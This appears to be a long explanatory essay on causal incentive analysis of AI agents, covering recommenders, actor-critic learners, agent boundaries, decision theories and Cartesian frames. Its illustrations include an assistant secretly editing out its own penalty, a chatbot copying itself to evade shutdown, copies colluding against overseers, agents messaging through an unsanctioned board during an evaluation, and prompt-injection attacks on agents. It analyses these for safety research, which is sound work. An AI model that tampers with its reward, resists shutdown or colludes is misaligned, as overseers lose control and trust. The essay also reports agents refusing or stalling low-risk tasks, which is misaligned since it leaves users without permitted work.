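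The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. For example, we could ask a mouse on the ice to make 100 moves and land on its chosen side either more than k times or at most k times. As k increases, a mouse that knows how often it slips would switch to the second goal at about k = 75, which reveals the slip rate. With P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the general bound on the estimation error is about 0.20 for sequences of 11 sub-goals and 0.065 for sequences of 101.

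An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have such a model. Its choices reveal which of two actions is more likely to succeed, but both might be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy reveals nothing more precise about the probabilities.

These results assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully and whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the case where the agent can't observe everything. Because the rules stay the same, a frozen policy can satisfy the 2025 theorem. It could contain an accurate model of the ice and still fail Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would keep using that model after the ice had melted.

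Using the 2025 theorem to infer an agent's model of the world also means assuming that its goals are known. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer goals from behaviour, but it assumes that the model of the world is known. Neither method is enough by itself for a trained system whose goals and beliefs are both unknown.

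## How the choice of variables changes the verdict

Kenton and colleagues' algorithms find arrows and decisions, but someone must first list the variables. Two accurate lists for the same system can lead to different conclusions about its incentives, and so can two readings of the same graph. Kenton and colleagues demonstrate both problems on systems that other researchers had already analysed.

### A recommender that optimises predicted clicks

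A recommender rewarded for clicks can have an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, because a path runs from posts through opinions to clicks. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding it instead for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. In their diagram, predicted clicks depend only on the posts and on a model of the user's original opinions. The posts still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the payoff, so the graphical test rules out the incentive.

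Whether this makes the system safe depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose the company trains the predictor on records of what past users saw and clicked. With the numbers from the background section, political posts left half their readers polarised and earned 2.5 clicks on average, while apolitical posts earned 2. The predictor learns these averages, so the system shows political posts. If the impressionable users had stayed moderate, political posts would have earned only 1.6 clicks, and the system would show apolitical ones. Its policy therefore depends on how political posts change people, even though its payoff is unaffected by any change in the current user.

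Kenton and colleagues draw this dependence in the mechanised graph:

how posts change opinions → how predicted clicks depend on posts → the system's decision rule

The ordinary game graph can't show the first of these arrows, because it connects the mechanisms of two variables that aren't decisions. Kenton and colleagues interpret the whole route as goal-directed influence on the user, since the system would adapt if its posts affected people differently.

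Everitt and colleagues had warned in the 2021 paper that the predictor must estimate whether the *original* user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. They suggested training it on how many clicks each post gets when offered individually. If a single post leaves opinions unchanged and 20% of users are already polarised, predicted clicks for political posts come to 1.6, and the system shows apolitical ones. The two training procedures lead to opposite policies although they have the same game graph.

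The system has no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions under either procedure, because changing this user's opinions doesn't change the predicted clicks once the company has fixed the predictor. The graphical test is correct here, but its result doesn't mean the system will avoid posts that polarise people.

As a fix, Kenton and colleagues propose trusting the graph only when no mechanism other than the agents' decision rules has incoming arrows. They consider this assumption reasonable in many cases, but it is hard to satisfy in machine learning, where developers often train the reward function on data about the people the system will affect. They also suggest extending the incentive tests to dependent mechanisms, but leave this to future work.

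They think the 2021 graph probably assumed a procedure that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe in detail in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. That paper calls a variable "delicate" if rewards for it are hard to specify and deliberately influencing it could easily cause harm. A user's political beliefs might be an example. Under the procedure, the system scores each action by the payoff that action would earn if the delicate variables took the values they would have had under a default action. If the default is to show apolitical posts, political posts again score 1.6.

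The incentive on opinions disappears because the system is now optimising in a modified model, in which its posts don't affect opinions. We have to apply the test to the graph of that model, not to the graph of the real environment. In the real environment posts still change opinions, so the system can still polarise people as a side effect. Suppose polarised users clicked on political posts seven times instead of four. Political posts would score 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.2, so the system would show them and polarise another 30 users in every 100, even though polarising them doesn't raise its score.

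Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge such side effects. Their method is safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They call proving stability an open challenge. They add that experiments can't in general identify the effects the method has to estimate beyond a single time step.

Benthall and Lujan still list, as one of the framework's applications, a design that prevents a recommender from polarising its users. Readers can rely on that description only if it also specifies how the system obtains its click predictions.

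### An actor and a critic

Actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, splits the learner into two parts. The critic gives every available action a score, which is the reward it expects from that action, and the actor chooses an action by these scores. The action changes the state of the environment, which determines the reward. In Kenton and colleagues' one-step version, the actor's payoff is the score of the action it chose, Y = Q(A). The critic's payoff is highest when that score matches the actual reward R:

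$$W=-(R-Y)^2$$

In an example with invented numbers, going left brings a reward of 1 and going right brings 3. The critic scores left 1 and right 3, so the actor goes right. If we swap the rewards but hold the critic's scores fixed, the actor still goes right, because its payoff depends on the score and not the reward. Once the critic has learned the new rewards, it scores left 3 and right 1, and the actor goes left, so the actor adapts to the environment only through the critic.

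There are at least three ways to draw this system:

| Graph | Decisions | Payoffs | Incentive to control state and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two agents** | action and scores | score of the action, accuracy of the score | none for either part with the other held fixed |
| **Critic as the only agent** | scores | accuracy of the score | none |
| **Coarse graph** | action | reward | possible |

In the two-agent graph, the actor's choice affects the state, but the state doesn't affect the actor's payoff. The critic's payoff depends on the reward, but its scores affect the state only by changing the actor's policy. If we fix either agent's policy and test the other agent, we find no instrumental control incentive on the state. Yet together the two agents steer the environment towards high reward. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the single-agent test doesn't apply here, and that a useful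 multi-agent concept would have to capture the actor and critic's joint influence.

The graph with the critic as its only agent treats the action as a chance node. Paul Christiano pointed out in 2019 that this seems a reasonable way to draw the system, and questioned whether incentive analysis could be reliable if it allows this. The test would imply that the system isn't trying to influence its environment, which is false in any practical sense. The discovery algorithms avoid the mistake because the actor's rule changes when the critic's scores change, so they mark the action as a decision.

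The coarse graph leaves out the critic and keeps only Action → State → Reward. The actor's indirect response to the environment then appears direct, so the algorithms find a single agent that values reward. As expected, this agent can have an instrumental control incentive on the state and the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider the coarse graph accurate but less detailed than the two-agent graph.

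The coarse graph does, however, assume that the system explores enough for the critic to score the unchosen actions correctly too. With the original rewards, suppose the critic scores left as 1 and right as 0. The actor goes left and receives a reward of 1, as the critic predicted. Neither the actor nor the critic can improve its own payoff alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but the system earns 1 when it could earn 3. If the actor sometimes tried going right, the critic would correct its score for right and the equilibrium would disappear.

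### Merging and dropping variables

The coarse graph drops variables and replaces the routes through them with direct arrows. One can also merge several variables into one, and Kenton and colleagues use both operations to show how an agent can emerge from a learning process. Their example is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward:

1. Draw two rounds, each with its own choice, reward and mechanisms. The choice rule in round two depends on what the algorithm chose and received in round one.
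2. Drop the choice and reward of round one. The way rewards work in round one now has a direct arrow to the choice rule in round two.
3. Merge the choice rules of the two rounds into one node, and do the same with the two reward mechanisms. To observe a merged node is to observe its round-two value, while to intervene on it is to change both rounds.

In the resulting single-round graph, the choice rule responds to how rewards work. The discovery algorithms label the choice as a decision and the reward as a utility.

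For the recommender, merging rounds can hide an important path. Suppose the company retrains its predictor every month on the latest clicks. A graph with separate months would contain the path

posts → opinions → clicks → next month's predictor → next month's predicted clicks

The system can have an instrumental control incentive on opinions if its payoff includes later months. In a graph of one month, the predictor is part of how the payoff works, and there is no path from the system's decision through opinions to its payoff.

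Dropping variables can also change which nodes count as decisions and utilities. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's reading is correct. If all three are in the graph, the algorithms label the blueprint a decision, the thermometer a chance node, and correctness a utility. The thermometer becomes a decision if the blueprint is left out, or a utility if correctness is left out.

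Kenton and colleagues find all three descriptions reasonable and conclude that a node's type is meaningful only relative to the other variables in the model. But the labels have different implications for a safety analysis. If we left clicks out of the original recommender graph, the algorithms would label the user's opinions as a payoff. We might then conclude that the system's ultimate goal is to polarise users, and overlook that rewarding it differently could change its behaviour.

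Kenton and colleagues advise including the variables that we care about or that an agent might use, and specifying how to measure and change each variable and its mechanism. They also recommend keeping decisions separate from decision rules. In 2021, Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt modelled agents whose actions a human can override, and drew an arrow from the override to the agent's policy. A reader could take this arrow to mean that the agent sees the override before it acts. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the agent doesn't observe the override, but its decision rule adapts to the way overrides work.

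### When decisions and payoffs are not connected as assumed

Even with suitable variables, the algorithms can mislabel nodes in games where agents share a payoff or where one agent can affect its own payoff only through another's policy. The algorithms' correctness theorem excludes both kinds of game. Kenton and colleagues believe that in both cases the mechanised graph is correct and the error arises only when the algorithm converts it to a game graph.

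Their example of a shared payoff is an assistance game, in which a human knows their own preferences and a robot has to infer them from what the human does. Because the algorithm merges the two into one agent, its graph can't represent the robot manipulating the human.

As an example of the other case, suppose a supplier chooses a product's quality at no cost, and a buyer decides whether to order without seeing the quality. The supplier's payoff depends only on whether the buyer orders. Whatever fixed rule the buyer follows, quality doesn't affect that payoff, so the algorithm labels both the supplier's decision and its payoff as chance nodes.

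But the supplier may still be able to influence the buyer through its reputation:

supplier's rule → buyer's rule → order → supplier's payoff

Kenton and colleagues assume that no agent exploits such a route. They do not establish which agents would learn to do so or how to extend the algorithm to detect them. This matters for AI systems that interact with the same people repeatedly, because those people can learn a system's policy and respond to it.

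### Who draws the graph

At present, a researcher usually decides what goes in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that the analyst must know the causal relationships, but argue that many of them follow directly from the design of the agent and its objective. In 2019, they noted that different algorithms and training methods can lead to different diagrams, so the description of a design has to include how its developers train it. Designers can also be wrong about what their systems can do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during an evaluation communicated through an unsanctioned message board. A diagram drawn beforehand would have had no arrows between these agents.

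In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model builds a causal influence diagram of a task before an agent starts it. The model uses functions from the PyCID library, and a program checks the diagram for loops and disconnected parts. The agent then receives the diagram as text, with instructions to reason about the consequences of its options before it acts. After each step, the model can revise the diagram.

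This made agents more cautious. On a benchmark of phone-control tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o refused 80% of the high-risk tasks, 54 percentage points more than with an existing safety prompt. On a benchmark of harmful code, its refusal rate rose from 31% to 47%, and the share of successful attacks fell from 54% to 42%. It also resisted seven of ten attacks that hid malicious instructions in messages or posts, up from one of ten.

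Revising the diagram was essential for the phone tasks. Without revision, the agent refused only 37% of the high-risk ones. In one task, the user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the conversation turns out to be about planning a theft. The first diagram didn't capture that danger. The model could add it to a node's description only after the agent had read the messages. Revision made almost no difference to refusals on the code benchmark, where the danger is usually visible in the code from the start.

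The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. It also made some agents complete up to 14% fewer low-risk phone tasks, mainly because they asked for consent before reading text messages. All the models tested date from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

These experiments don't show that the diagrams were correct. The program checks only their structure, so an arrow can pass even if the causal claim behind it is false. A model that overlooks a consequence when it acts may also leave it out of the diagram. Hahm and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added incorrect nodes in response to planted instructions, so an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to corrupt its diagram too. The agent reads the diagram as a list of nodes and arrows, and nobody applies the graphical incentive tests to it. Part of the improvement may come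 from using more computation to consider possible consequences.

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, automates a different step, deciding where to put the value nodes. The proposal starts from a definition of what x adds to the total value when we already have y:

$$u(x\mid y)=u(x,y)-u(y)$$

The "value Causal Markov Condition" requires that, once we fix a variable's direct effects, the value it adds can depend on no other variables except its causes. This mirrors the usual rule for probabilities, in which fixing a variable's direct causes makes it independent of everything except its effects. If the condition holds, total value is a sum of one term per variable, each depending only on that variable and its direct effects. To build the diagram, the algorithm adds a value node for each variable that matters in its own right, with arrows into the node from that variable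 and its direct effects.

The condition applies only if the graph includes every shared effect of any two variables. Vassend gives the example of orange juice and a medicine that together cause a nasty side effect. Suppose the juice is worth 1, the medicine 5 and the side effect −8. If the graph omits the side effect, the total value of taking both is 1 + 5 = 6. Adding the missing node changes the total to 1 + 5 − 8 = −2.

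This makes a diagram easier to correct, because after adding a shared effect we need to reconsider only the values of that effect and its direct causes. But the algorithm can't detect that the side effect is missing, because it takes the causal graph and the list of variables that matter in their own right as inputs. The condition is also a proposal about how values should fit a causal graph, and a trained system's payoff need not satisfy it.

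## The objection that the boundary is drawn in advance

A modeller who lists the variables of a system and marks some of them as decisions has also settled where the agent ends and its environment begins. One can object to causal games as a whole because this agent–environment boundary has to be in place before any analysis:

1. A game graph needs its variables, its node types and the owner of each decision and payoff from the start.
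2. Real agents are embedded in the world. They consist of the same kinds of parts as everything around them, so it is possible to copy, modify or merge them.
3. Important safety problems move the boundary, for example when a system rewrites itself or builds a successor.
4. The framework therefore assumes an answer to part of what it should explain.

The claim that real agents are embedded comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a controller. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, hold all of it in his mind, and never think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, and can reason about and improve herself because she is made of the same parts as the rest of the world.

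Demski and Garrabrant's main example of a theory about agents like Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. They also criticise the general practice of treating a decision as a search for the action that scores highest on a given function. They were not discussing causal games, so the four-step argument extends their general point to a different framework.

One of their puzzles shows how much the analysis depends on the boundary. An agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. If it knows its own code well enough to be certain that it will take the $5, calculating its expected payoff given that it takes the $10 requires dividing by the probability that it takes the $10, which is zero.

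An agent that relies on formal proofs can fail in a stranger way. Suppose its program takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the claim "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If this claim had a proof, a long enough search would find it and the agent would take the $5. The claim would then be true, because the agent would get $5 and would not take the $10, and in logic an if–then statement is true whenever its condition is false. According to Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of some claim would make the claim true, one can prove the claim itself. So the proof exists, and an agent with enough time to search takes the $5.

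A causal graph avoids both problems. If we use do() to set the decision to "take the $10", the payoff is $10 even if the agent was certain to do otherwise. But we can do this only because someone has already drawn a decision node with an arrow to the money. Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who can plug different agents into a problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work".

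In the closing chapter of his thesis, Carey names three limits of causal models of incentives: people need to know a lot about a system before they can apply the graphical tests, the tests show whether an incentive can be present but not how strong it is, and several definitions compare outcomes that could never occur together. All three can arise even when nobody doubts where the agent's boundary lies, so the boundary objection, if it succeeds, adds a fourth limit that Carey does not list.

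### What experiments leave to the modeller

The discovery algorithms of Kenton and colleagues infer node types and owners from experiments, which weakens the claim that both must be specified in advance. But the modeller still has to supply the variables and a way to measure and change each one.

Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that are logically independent, so that no value of one variable excludes a value of another. This advice is hard to apply to embedded agents. Suppose two servers run the same program. If an engineer can alter the program on one server but not the other, the program has two decision rules, one for each server. If the engineer can change only the shared source code, then "honest on the first server, dishonest on the second" is impossible, and the modeller should use a single variable. So the number of decision rules in the graph, and perhaps the number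 of agents, depends on which interventions the modeller has in mind.

The Causal Incentives Working Group has suggested ways to derive an agent's boundary from the analysis instead of assuming it. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent's "cognitive boundary", which encloses the events that it cares to measure or influence. Anything without value of information lies outside the part it cares to measure, and anything without value of control lies outside the part it cares to influence. For the grade-prediction system, gender lies outside both parts, while the applicant's school may lie inside both. However, we can calculate these values only for a given decision and payoff, so we must already have identified the agent. The cognitive boundary also describes what an agent is concerned with and doesn't identify which hardware or code belongs to it.

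MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, treat separation from the environment as a matter of degree. A cell wall, skin or the encryption of a company's internal emails separates an inside from an outside, and d-separation can express this separation in a causal graph. This approach doesn't assume a sharp boundary, but it still requires variables for the inside, the outside and what separates them.

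### An agent that edits its own program

A causal game can represent change by giving each time step its own nodes. If this works for changes to an agent's policy, it may also work for a moving boundary.

We can test this on the AI assistant that reports whether a system is faulty. It gets 1 whenever the system runs and loses 2 whenever a faulty system runs, and one system in five is faulty. With a trusting overseer, it earns 0.8 by reporting honestly. Now suppose that, before it inspects anything, the assistant can secretly delete the penalty from its own code. The edited assistant would always report "clean", so every system would run. By the original payoff, this is worth

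$$0.8\times1+0.2\times(1-2)=0.6$$

By the edited assistant's own payoff, it is worth 1.

The most direct way to draw the edit would be an arrow from the editing action to the mechanism variable that holds the later reporting rule. The mechanised graphs of Kenton and colleagues have no such arrows. Object-level variables can affect each other, but their algorithm returns an error if it detects one affecting a mechanism. This fits their interpretation of mechanisms as settled before a round of the game begins, whereas the edit happens during the round.

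The alternative is to make the later program an ordinary variable:

Edit → Program → Report → Run → payoff

The modeller then has to decide what kind of node each of these is and which payoff counts. Three choices give three different answers:

| How the modeller draws it | Value of keeping the code | Value of editing it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent makes both decisions, Edit and Report, for the original payoff** | 0.8 | 0.8 | either |
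| **The later program is a chance node, and the original payoff counts** | 0.8 | 0.6 | keep |
| **The later program is a chance node, and the payoff it registers counts** | 0.8 | 1 | edit |

The model in the first row assumes that the assistant keeps pursuing the original payoff whatever it does to its code, so the edit has no effect and the model rules out the event we wanted to study. If the model instead represents the later program as a chance node and keeps the original payoff, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on its own program, because an edited program would serve its present goal less well. If the model uses the payoff that the later program registers, the example becomes a case of reward tampering.

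So causal games can represent self-modification and are useful for analysing it. For example, if the overseer could see the edit, they would stop every system that made it, and editing would earn 0 under either payoff. An experimenter could also help settle the choice between the last two rows by offering a real system the edit and seeing whether it accepts.

The first of two remaining difficulties is that a node has the same type in every outcome of a game graph. Suppose the assistant can replace itself with either a fixed table of responses or a better learner. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the later report is a decision node if it comes from a learner that adapts, and a chance node if it comes from the table. A modeller can get round this by drawing a separate node for each case, with a dummy value for the program that isn't installed.

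Programs that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. The variable Program needs a list of possible values, but an assistant that writes better code than its designers won't be choosing from their list. Demski and Garrabrant raise a similar problem for theories in which an agent follows whatever plan its earlier self would have chosen. The earlier self would have to foresee every situation, but an embedded agent must be able to think of new possibilities.

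MacDermott and colleagues suggest in a footnote that one could model an agent's preferences about its own preferences with another layer, "mechanism nodes for mechanism nodes". The assistant's wish to keep its penalty might then be a variable that helps determine its reporting rule. They do not develop the idea, and if the agent could also edit the new layer, the model would need another layer.

### An agent that copies itself

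In the introduction to his thesis, Carey lists copying among the ways a shutdown button can fail, because a system's copies may keep influencing its environment after it has shut down. His shutdown model with Everitt allows for this by defining shutdown to include any agents the system has created.

The chatbot from the shutdown example shows how much depends on that definition. Half of its users gain 1 if the conversation continues, and half lose 3. Suppose the chatbot starts a copy on another server before anyone can ask it to stop, and the copy continues every conversation regardless of what the user wants. If "shutdown" includes the copy, the chatbot is not obedient, because a request doesn't shut everything down. If "shutdown" means only the original, the chatbot is obedient but not cautious, because shutting down the original leaves users with the copy and an average utility of −1.

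Whichever definition the modeller uses, one of the three conditions fails, so the guarantee of safety does not apply. The boundary only affects which condition fails. The conclusion is the same because the guarantee concerns the user's total utility, which counts harm from any source. A modeller who never considered the copy would also leave the harm it causes out of the total, and could then wrongly conclude that the chatbot is safe.

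The boundary can also change the conclusion when copies of a program interact. Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the modeller draws two agents, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. If the modeller reasons that identical code must produce identical moves, there is only one rule to choose, and cooperating gives each copy 2 instead of 1. Demski and Garrabrant note that whether you control both copies or only one depends on where you draw the boundary around "yourself".

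The difference matters for AI safety. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, observe that some safety proposals use several AI systems to police one another, in the hope that the systems will settle into an equilibrium of mutual defection. Systems that reason about their own copies might instead cooperate and collude against their overseers.

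### A predictor that reads the policy

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's policy affects the world other than through its action. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or just the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take just that box.

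*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) criticised causal reasoning for doing badly on problems of this sort. It held that graphical models could plausibly capture some of the difficult cases, but that it was "not yet obvious how". MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli do it with mechanism variables. The action and the prediction have no causal arrow between them, since changing either would leave the other as it was. The connection runs through the agent's decision rule:

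decision rule → how the predictor predicts → prediction → payoff

The graph doesn't settle what the agent should do. It does show precisely how the main decision theories differ:

- Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence. An agent that takes only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and one that takes both can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. It recommends taking one box.
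- Causal decision theory intervenes on the action. This cuts the link between the action and the decision rule, so the contents of the opaque box stay the same and taking both boxes always brings an extra $1,000.
- Functional decision theory intervenes on the decision rule. The prediction lies downstream of the rule, so the comparison is again between $990,000 and $11,000.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes the contrast similarly. A causal agent intervenes on a physical fact about what its body does, while a functional agent intervenes on a logical fact about how its decision function behaves.

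In a second version, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. An arrow now runs from the prediction to the action. Evidential and causal agents both take what they see as given, so when they see the million, they take both boxes to get the extra $1,000. They therefore rarely see the million, and they average $11,000. An agent that always leaves the $1,000 when the large box is full averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

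MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if it evaluates whole decision rules without first taking the agent's observations into account. They keep this property separate from the question of what counts as a cause. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, intervening on one copy's rule could mean altering the compiled program on one machine, which leaves the other copy unchanged, or altering how the shared source code compiles everywhere, which changes both. Only the second, "logical" reading makes cooperation worthwhile for an agent that reasons causally.

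| Theory | Quantity to maximise | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Copies in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidential** | $\mathbb E[U\mid D=d,\mathrm{obs}]$ | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| **Causal** | $\mathbb E[U\mid \mathrm{do}(D=d),\mathrm{obs}]$ | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| **Updateless evidential** | $\mathbb E[U\mid \tilde D=\tilde d]$ | one box | one box | cooperate |
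| **Updateless causal** | $\mathbb E[U\mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde D=\tilde d)]$, physical | one box | one box | defect |
| **Functional** | $\mathbb E[U\mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde D=\tilde d)]$, logical | one box | one box | cooperate |

Here D is the action, D̃ is the decision rule and "obs" is what the agent observes.

The graphs also help separate coherent puzzles from incoherent ones. Suppose the predictor with the transparent boxes tried to predict the action itself, and the agent's rule was to take one box only if the million was missing. Every prediction would then be wrong, so no predictor could be 99% accurate. In the graph, the prediction and the action would depend on each other, forming a loop. If the prediction depends on the agent's decision rule instead, the loop disappears. For example, the predictor could predict what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which is part of its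 rule.

All this is a substantial reply to the claim that real agents lack well-defined output channels. A policy that others can read is a second output, and mechanism variables represent it in the graph. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might benefit the agent because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, but an agent with a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job. An agent that learned about theft only from its own random experiments would wrongly conclude that a policy of stealing was beneficial. A mechanised graph represents the random theft as a change to an action and the policy of stealing as a change to a decision rule, and the interviewer responds only to the decision rule.

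The account has gaps, most of which MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. An experimenter could learn what causal decision theory requires by randomly assigning actions to similar agents, as long as the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. For evidential decision theory, observing such agents' choices would be enough. No comparable experiment is known for a logical intervention, because there is no formal theory of what would change if a piece of code behaved differently everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using updateless evidential decision theory as a substitute, since it requires only observed frequencies and seems to differ from functional decision theory only in cases that philosophers consider poorly defined.

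MacDermott and colleagues also treat only problems with a single decision, from the point of view of one agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the logical graph has an arrow from "my" rule to my copy's rule. From the copy's point of view, the arrow would point the other way. They mention drawing both arrows but set that option aside, so they have to decide which of the two programs is the agent before they can draw the graph.

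The tests for incentives don't yet account for any of this. No path runs from the action to the prediction, so the usual test rules out an instrumental control incentive on the prediction. But an agent that follows functional decision theory chooses its rule partly for the effect the rule has on what the predictor does. Earlier incentive analysis assumed that agents follow causal decision theory, and MacDermott and colleagues leave the analysis of other decision theories to future work.

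### Boundaries that depend on the observer

Perhaps the demand for a boundary that nobody has to draw is a mistake. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency has to be relative to a reference frame. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. In their view, each of these four properties depends on a choice by the observer:

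- **Boundary.** Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, a learning system with a neural network might include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Quantities such as the best policy can differ between the two.
- **Source of action.** Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues, who had already called the modeller's choice of variables a frame.
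- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees does exactly what a device with that goal would do. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed table from observations to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the table counts.

This reply to the boundary objection accepts that causal games assume where the agent ends, but denies that this is a defect. On this view, every other theory of agency must make such an assumption too, so it makes no sense to criticise one framework for it.

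The argument doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Abel and colleagues call it purely philosophical, and they have not yet defined reference frames mathematically or proved their main claim. They also call the observer's choices arbitrary, but the result can depend on those choices without their being arbitrary. For example, a frame that leaves out a chatbot's copies is worse for someone who wants to know whether users are safe. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose between frames, though they suggest that an answer could build on Dennett's idea of asking which description is most useful.

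The reply also doesn't solve the problem of moving boundaries. In physics, an object's speed depends on the observer's frame, but exact rules convert a speed from one frame to another, and some quantities are the same in all frames. Nothing comparable exists yet for agency. When a system edits or copies itself, the modeller needs to know how conclusions about the old system carry over to the new one, and knowing that both boundaries were chosen doesn't help with that.

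Without such rules, a modeller can still repeat an analysis with the boundary in different places and see which conclusions stay the same. The copying chatbot lost its guarantee of safety under both definitions of shutdown, so that result is fairly robust. The prediction for two copies in a prisoner's dilemma changed from defection to cooperation, so the modeller can't rely on the graph alone in that case. Someone would have to find out how the program behaves when it knows it is facing its own copy.

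## Formalisms that do not start from a given agent

To check whether a conclusion holds for different boundaries between agent and environment, a modeller using causal games has to draw a new graph of the same world by hand for each boundary. Some researchers have proposed formalisms that start from a set of possible worlds, a table of data or a stream of observations, and treat an agent as one way of dividing these up. The proposals differ in what the modeller must supply, whether the boundary can move, and whether we can compute anything about incentives.

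### Cartesian frames

A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair:

$$\cdot : A\times E\to W$$

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, describe it as a generalised decision matrix. The main example in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* is a person who may carry an umbrella on a day when it may rain:

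| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

The frame has no built-in outputs or inputs, so we derive them from the table. An agent can ensure a fact if the fact is true in every cell of some row, and prevent it if the fact is false in every cell of some row. It controls a fact if it can do both. This person controls whether they have an umbrella but not whether it rains.

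An agent can observe a fact if it can make its choice depend on that fact. More exactly, for any two options a and b, it must have an option that gives the same result as a wherever the fact holds and the same result as b wherever it doesn't. The person can't observe the rain, because no row stands for "umbrella only if it rains". They could observe it if we added that row and its opposite.

We can divide the same four worlds between agent and environment in other ways. The table below omits facts that hold in all four worlds or in none.

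| Agent | Agent's options | Environment's options | Agent controls | Agent observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The person** | umbrella or not | rain or sun | the umbrella | nothing |
| **The weather** | rain or sun | umbrella or not | the rain | nothing |
| **Person and weather together** | all four worlds | only one | everything | nothing |
| **A powerless bystander** | only one | all four worlds | nothing | everything |

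The last row holds because an agent with a single option trivially has every conditional policy. In general, no agent can observe what it controls. If the person could observe whether they had an umbrella, they would have an option of carrying one exactly when they weren't, which is impossible.

Frames also have operations for moving the boundary. Externalising moves part of an agent into its environment, and internalising does the reverse. If we treat the chatbot and the copy it starts as one agent, that agent has four options, because each program can stop or continue, and it can ensure that every conversation ends. If we externalise the copy, the original has only two options and can no longer ensure this, because the copy may continue whatever the original does. The whole agent can always ensure whatever one of its parts can ensure alone, by making the same choice for that part. This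 gives us at least one exact rule for converting conclusions from one boundary to another.

Another operation changes the level of detail. Suppose someone may ask for chocolate, and the kitchen has either apples or oranges, with or without chocolate. If we care only about the person's enjoyment, and they like both fruits equally, the four possible kitchens reduce to two, one with chocolate and one without.

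We can't predict what an agent will do from any of this. In another example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver values the seaside road at 7 in sun, 5 under cloud and 1 in rain, and a country road at 6 in any weather. If the day will be either sunny or rainy, she should take the seaside road only if the probability of sun is above 5/6. The frame doesn't include that probability, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding one to future work. Without it, we can only rule out options that are worse than another option in every weather, such as a highway always worth 5.

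The modeller must still supply the possible worlds, and each frame assumes that its agent can freely choose any row. In the $5 and $10 problem, a frame therefore takes as given what would happen if the agent took the $10, as a causal graph does.

### Variables derived from a factorisation

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) objects that Pearl's method for inferring causes from data starts with a list of variables, and that its conclusions depend heavily on this list. His alternative starts with a finite set of distinguishable outcomes. A variable is any way of sorting the outcomes into groups. A factorisation is a set of variables for which every combination of values corresponds to exactly one outcome.

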